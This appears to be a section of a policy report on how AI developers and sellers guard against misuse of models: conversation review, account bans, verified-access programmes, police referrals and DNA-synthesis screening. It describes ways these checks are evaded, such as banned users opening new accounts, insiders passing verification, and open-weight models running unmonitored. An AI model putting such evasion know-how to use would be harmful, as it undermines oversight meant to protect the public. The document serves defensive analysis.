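Some safeguards review the whole conversation so far, and sometimes the user's earlier chats. If these suggest harmful intent, the model can answer more cautiously, or an automated system can end the conversation or send it to a human reviewer. GPT-6 Astra's test results suggest that models are getting better at recognising intent from whole conversations.

OpenAI announced further changes of this kind on 30 October 2026. ChatGPT will become more cautious with information that someone could misuse when recent chats contain warning signs of violence, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). OpenAI can then withhold an answer from one user while still giving it to others.

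Under a strict content rule in the same announcement, ChatGPT will give less detail about past mass attacks, including how the attackers obtained their weapons and equipment. The rule applies whatever the user's reason for asking, even when the information is available elsewhere online. Content-based safeguards can therefore cover procurement if the subject is narrow enough. OpenAI evidently accepts that historians and journalists will lose some useful detail. A similar rule about customs procedures would protect far fewer people, even though it would affect far more users.

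Constantin (2026) reports in *ChatGPT teen safety* that OpenAI is also limiting practical weapons information for users under 18. That rule depends on how old OpenAI thinks the user is.

Conversations about violence are often ambiguous. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) notes that people discuss violence when they are frightened by the news, writing fiction or trying to understand history. Long conversations contain the most context, but Gizmodo reported that OpenAI has acknowledged its models' safety performance can degrade over longer interactions. And if an expert asks two ordinary questions without giving a reason, reading the whole conversation adds almost nothing.

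The published results for Astra come from tests, so they do not show what share of harmful conversations OpenAI catches in real use. The company has promised a community safety report for early 2027. According to Sina's *OpenAI将于2027年初发布首份安全报告* (2026), it will cover the second half of 2026 and include the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards. To work out the share caught, readers will need an estimate of how many harmful conversations the safeguards missed, as well as the number of interventions.

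### Investigating an account's history

Investigators can look at a longer period and at information outside the messages. In the study of 832 banned accounts, Guru and colleagues drew on activity across Anthropic's chat product, coding tool and developer interface, as well as intelligence from public and internal sources. Automated safeguards found some of the accounts, and the company's Threat Intelligence team found others.

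This method works better than a filter for operational help. An investigator who learns that an account belongs to a weapons manufacturer can interpret its purchasing questions differently. The highest-scoring campaign in that study, for instance, stood out for its coordination, which an investigator can see only by looking at many requests together.

The developer can then close the account, improve its classifiers or warn others. Anthropic shares technical indicators and findings with partners in government and industry. But an investigation takes much longer than a filter, so the model may already have given the help by the time anyone acts, as happened in one of the GAO's tests.

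A banned user may return with a new account. Shankar (2026) reports in *OpenAI pledges to improve safety measures following B.C. shooting* that OpenAI banned the Tumbler Ridge attacker's account in June 2025, but the attacker opened a second one. Developers also cannot see what a banned user asks another company's model unless the companies share information.

The main objection to this kind of monitoring is that it intrudes on the privacy of people who have done nothing wrong. Even the Frontier Model Forum, which represents the companies that do the monitoring, says that developers find it hard to define an abusive pattern without violating users' privacy or flagging harmless research. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued in 2025 that conversations with an AI deserve protection like those with a doctor or lawyer, but he made exceptions for serious threats. OpenAI's current policy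 is to monitor use "with privacy safeguards in place and clear review processes".

The privacy objection is particularly strong for operational questions, because a developer looking for suspicious patterns in purchases, travel and legal questions would have to examine some of the most ordinary parts of people's lives. Investigating only accounts that had already raised some other concern would reduce the intrusion, but it would miss skilled actors who had raised none, and published ban totals do not include them.

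### Verified access for professionals

In a verified-access programme, users give the developer evidence about themselves before asking questions, and the developer then relaxes some of its safeguards for them. The largest programmes are in cybersecurity, where defenders and attackers use many of the same techniques.

| Programme | Who can apply | What approval allows |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Defensive security work with fewer blocks |
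| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Authorised attacks that test a system's security |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Authorised tests of critical infrastructure |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organisations, governments and adult individuals | Defensive security work with fewer refusals on some models |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Advanced security testing and specialised cyber models |
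| OpenAI, Trusted Access for Biology | Organisations | Approved life-science research |

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* asks individuals for government-issued photo identification and organisations for their registration details. Applicants also describe their security work and must supply more evidence for the higher tiers. Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized Access in collaboration with the US government. All tiers still forbid extortion, physical damage and any request with a stated malicious intent.

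The October 2026 version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* page also gives reasons the company may reject an organisation. Anthropic considers who the work is ultimately for, and whether someone could divert the organisation's access or force it to hand that access over. The company is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. This information would not normally appear in a request to a chatbot.

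OpenAI considers similar evidence for Daybreak, including the applicant's identity and intended use. It began the scheme in February 2026 with automated identity checks and later added more tiers, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. Since a verified account would be valuable to a thief, OpenAI also requires individual members to sign in with a hardware-backed passkey, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*.

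The biology programme comes closest to operational help. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* lists regulatory, quality-assurance and compliance work among the approved uses. A laboratory could therefore establish its purpose once, in its application, instead of in every question about permits. OpenAI limits its most capable life-science model, GPT-Rosalind, to eligible institutions, which apply separately through the process described in *Request access*.

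These programmes mainly restore technical help that the standard safeguards would block. Most operational questions need no special access because developers already allow them. If developers began blocking them, they would have to verify customs brokers, office managers, people shipping parcels and anyone else with an ordinary reason to ask. That would be impractical, unlike checking a few dozen security testers at a company.

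Verification also does little to stop a malicious insider, because a skilled actor with a real job at a respected laboratory has the right identity and a plausible purpose. Chan and colleagues warn that insiders can bypass verification and monitoring, which makes safeguards on the model less effective. OpenAI responds by making the laboratory share responsibility. Its biology customers must have controls against insider misuse, name a person to oversee access, and report suspected misuse within 24 hours. An insider's coworkers can notice things that OpenAI can't, such as a scientist ordering supplies for a project that does not exist.

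The checks can go wrong. OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process for individual Daybreak Blue accounts, removed access from those affected and asked them to apply again. It did not explain whether the fault had let in anyone who should have been rejected. Approved users can still run into blocks. Some honest professionals have no way to qualify because Daybreak is not available in their region.

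Verification also raises privacy problems. The Frontier Model Forum notes that verification can exclude people with legitimate reasons to remain anonymous. Anthropic requires most members of its cyber programme to let it retain their data to monitor for misuse, and human reviewers may examine conversations that its systems flag. This is awkward for companies with confidential code. Anthropic already makes exceptions for some customers, and it plans to let eligible organisations keep the data in cloud systems they control.

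Neither company reports on its programme pages how many applicants it rejects or how many approved users later misuse their access. Without these figures, it is impossible to tell whether verification keeps malicious users out or mostly adds paperwork for people who would have behaved well anyway.

### Reports to the police

Developers sometimes report users to the police. At OpenAI, an automated system flags conversations in which someone appears to be planning to harm others, and a human reviewer decides whether the threat is imminent enough to report. The police can then investigate in ways a company cannot, such as by visiting the person.

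OpenAI banned the Tumbler Ridge attacker's first account but did not alert the police because it had not identified "credible or imminent planning", Global News reports. In February 2026, OpenAI told the Canadian government that it had since made its criteria more flexible. A user may be dangerous without having discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. OpenAI said it would report the attacker's first account under the new rules.

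The old standard relied partly on planning details, such as an attack's target and timing, so it could miss someone who talked about violence but did the planning elsewhere. A more flexible standard should catch more of these people, but it will also bring the police to more people who would never have hurt anyone.

OpenAI made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. The company published no baseline (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*) and did not break the figure down. The total does not show how many referrals led to an arrest, how many concerned harmless people, or how many dangerous users OpenAI failed to report. A rise in the number could mean that OpenAI got better at finding threats, that it became quicker to call the police, or that more people made threats.

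Police and other agencies can also ask for data. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 146 government requests for users' content in the first half of 2026, along with 620 for other data and 28 emergency requests. OpenAI made more referrals on its own initiative in one quarter than it received requests for content in the previous six months. The two figures measure different things, but the comparison matters for privacy because government requests for content normally have to meet legal requirements, while a company decides for itself whether to make a voluntary referral.

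Anthropic reports users too. Wilkins (2026) writes in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* that a Florida woman faces a felony charge after telling Claude about violent ideas. Anthropic also reported a San Francisco user who allegedly threatened its chief executive. Brinsa (2026) objects in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* that the company made both referrals within six weeks without having published a threshold for either.

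Users have good reason to want to know when a company may report a private conversation to the police. Otherwise, someone with violent thoughts might avoid talking about them, even to ask for help. Publishing detailed criteria would help dangerous people avoid being reported, but a company could safely publish who decides, how it corrects mistakes and how many reports proved unfounded.

Referral to the police does little against a skilled actor who asks only ordinary questions. The police need some reason to suspect a crime, and a question about how long a permit takes does not give them one. Even a perfect referral system would require the developer to find other evidence first.

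### Checks by sellers, whichever adviser the buyer used

Conversation review, account investigations and verified access all depend on the developer running the model. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, so that anyone can run it on their own computer. When someone does, the developer doesn't receive their messages, so it has no account to review or conversation to report. The developer may still have trained the model to refuse some requests, but the Frontier Model Forum says this training can be less robust in models with published weights.

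Specialised biological tools are often open as well. Chan and colleagues cite a survey in which 61.5% of the tools classified as potentially dangerous were fully open-source. The Frontier Model Forum considers protections outside the model especially important because it expects capable models to become cheaper and more widespread, which could eventually make the safeguards on any one company's model obsolete.

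A seller's check is one such protection. The seller knows what the customer has ordered, who the customer claims to be and where the goods are going. If the goods are controlled and the buyer cannot show a legitimate need, the seller can refuse the order or alert the authorities. This check works the same way whether the buyer planned the purchase with Claude, a model on a laptop, a consultant or a library book.

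An invented example shows what such a check adds. Suppose that a developer's monitoring stops 30% of malicious buyers and the seller's checks stop 50%. If the two work independently, then:

share who get through = (1 − 0.3) × (1 − 0.5) = 0.35

If the buyers run a model on their own computers, the developer stops none of them, but the seller's check still stops 50%.

DNA synthesis companies make checks of this kind. They compare orders with databases of dangerous sequences and may verify the customer's identity, institution and stated research purpose. Chan and colleagues call synthesis a critical control point because it turns a digital design into physical material. But screening has gaps. Databases are incomplete, and systems that look for similarity to known threats may miss hazardous sequences that are very different from them. Some laboratories can also make DNA on their own benchtop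 machines instead of ordering it.

Legal requirements for screening have been uneven. As of December 2024, the US framework that Batalis described applied to orders for federally funded research. President Trump revoked the executive order behind it in January 2025, and in May he told officials to revise or replace the framework. The Frontier Model Forum noted in July 2025 that no law required screening and that some companies did not screen. Companies that screen orders may lose business to those that don't, and a malicious buyer needs to find only one company that doesn't screen.

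Sellers of specialised equipment and sensitive biological materials can also verify their customers. Governments restrict exports of certain pathogens, toxins and equipment, although these controls apply only to goods that cross a border and work best when countries cooperate. These checks create paperwork for legitimate researchers, but they affect far fewer people than a chatbot that refuses procurement questions would, because they apply only to people who try to buy the goods.

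The Frontier Model Forum does not recommend a best combination of safeguards, because researchers are still studying how well safeguards resist new kinds of attack. It describes the weaknesses of sellers' checks but gives no figures for how many malicious orders they stop. Even a count of blocked orders would not show how well the checks work, because the count would fall if the checks deterred people with bad intentions from trying to buy.

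Checks by sellers also cover only part of operational help. Drawing up a timetable, dividing labour and checking legality involve no purchase, and many useful purchases are too ordinary to control. But a project that depends on a controlled item cannot be completed with good advice alone.

Insiders are the hardest case for both sellers and verified access, because both rely heavily on the customer's institution. In the invented example, suppose half the malicious buyers are insiders whom neither the seller nor the developer ever stops. If the seller stops all the others and the developer stops 60% of them, their average rates are still 50% and 30%, but 50% of malicious buyers now get through instead of 35%. The developer's monitoring adds nothing, because it stops only people the seller would have stopped anyway.

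A better check on insiders would need evidence from someone other than the buyer. OpenAI suggests that its biology customers separate duties in privileged roles so that no one person controls a whole process. Laboratories can do the same for purchasing by requiring a colleague who knows the research to approve each controlled order.
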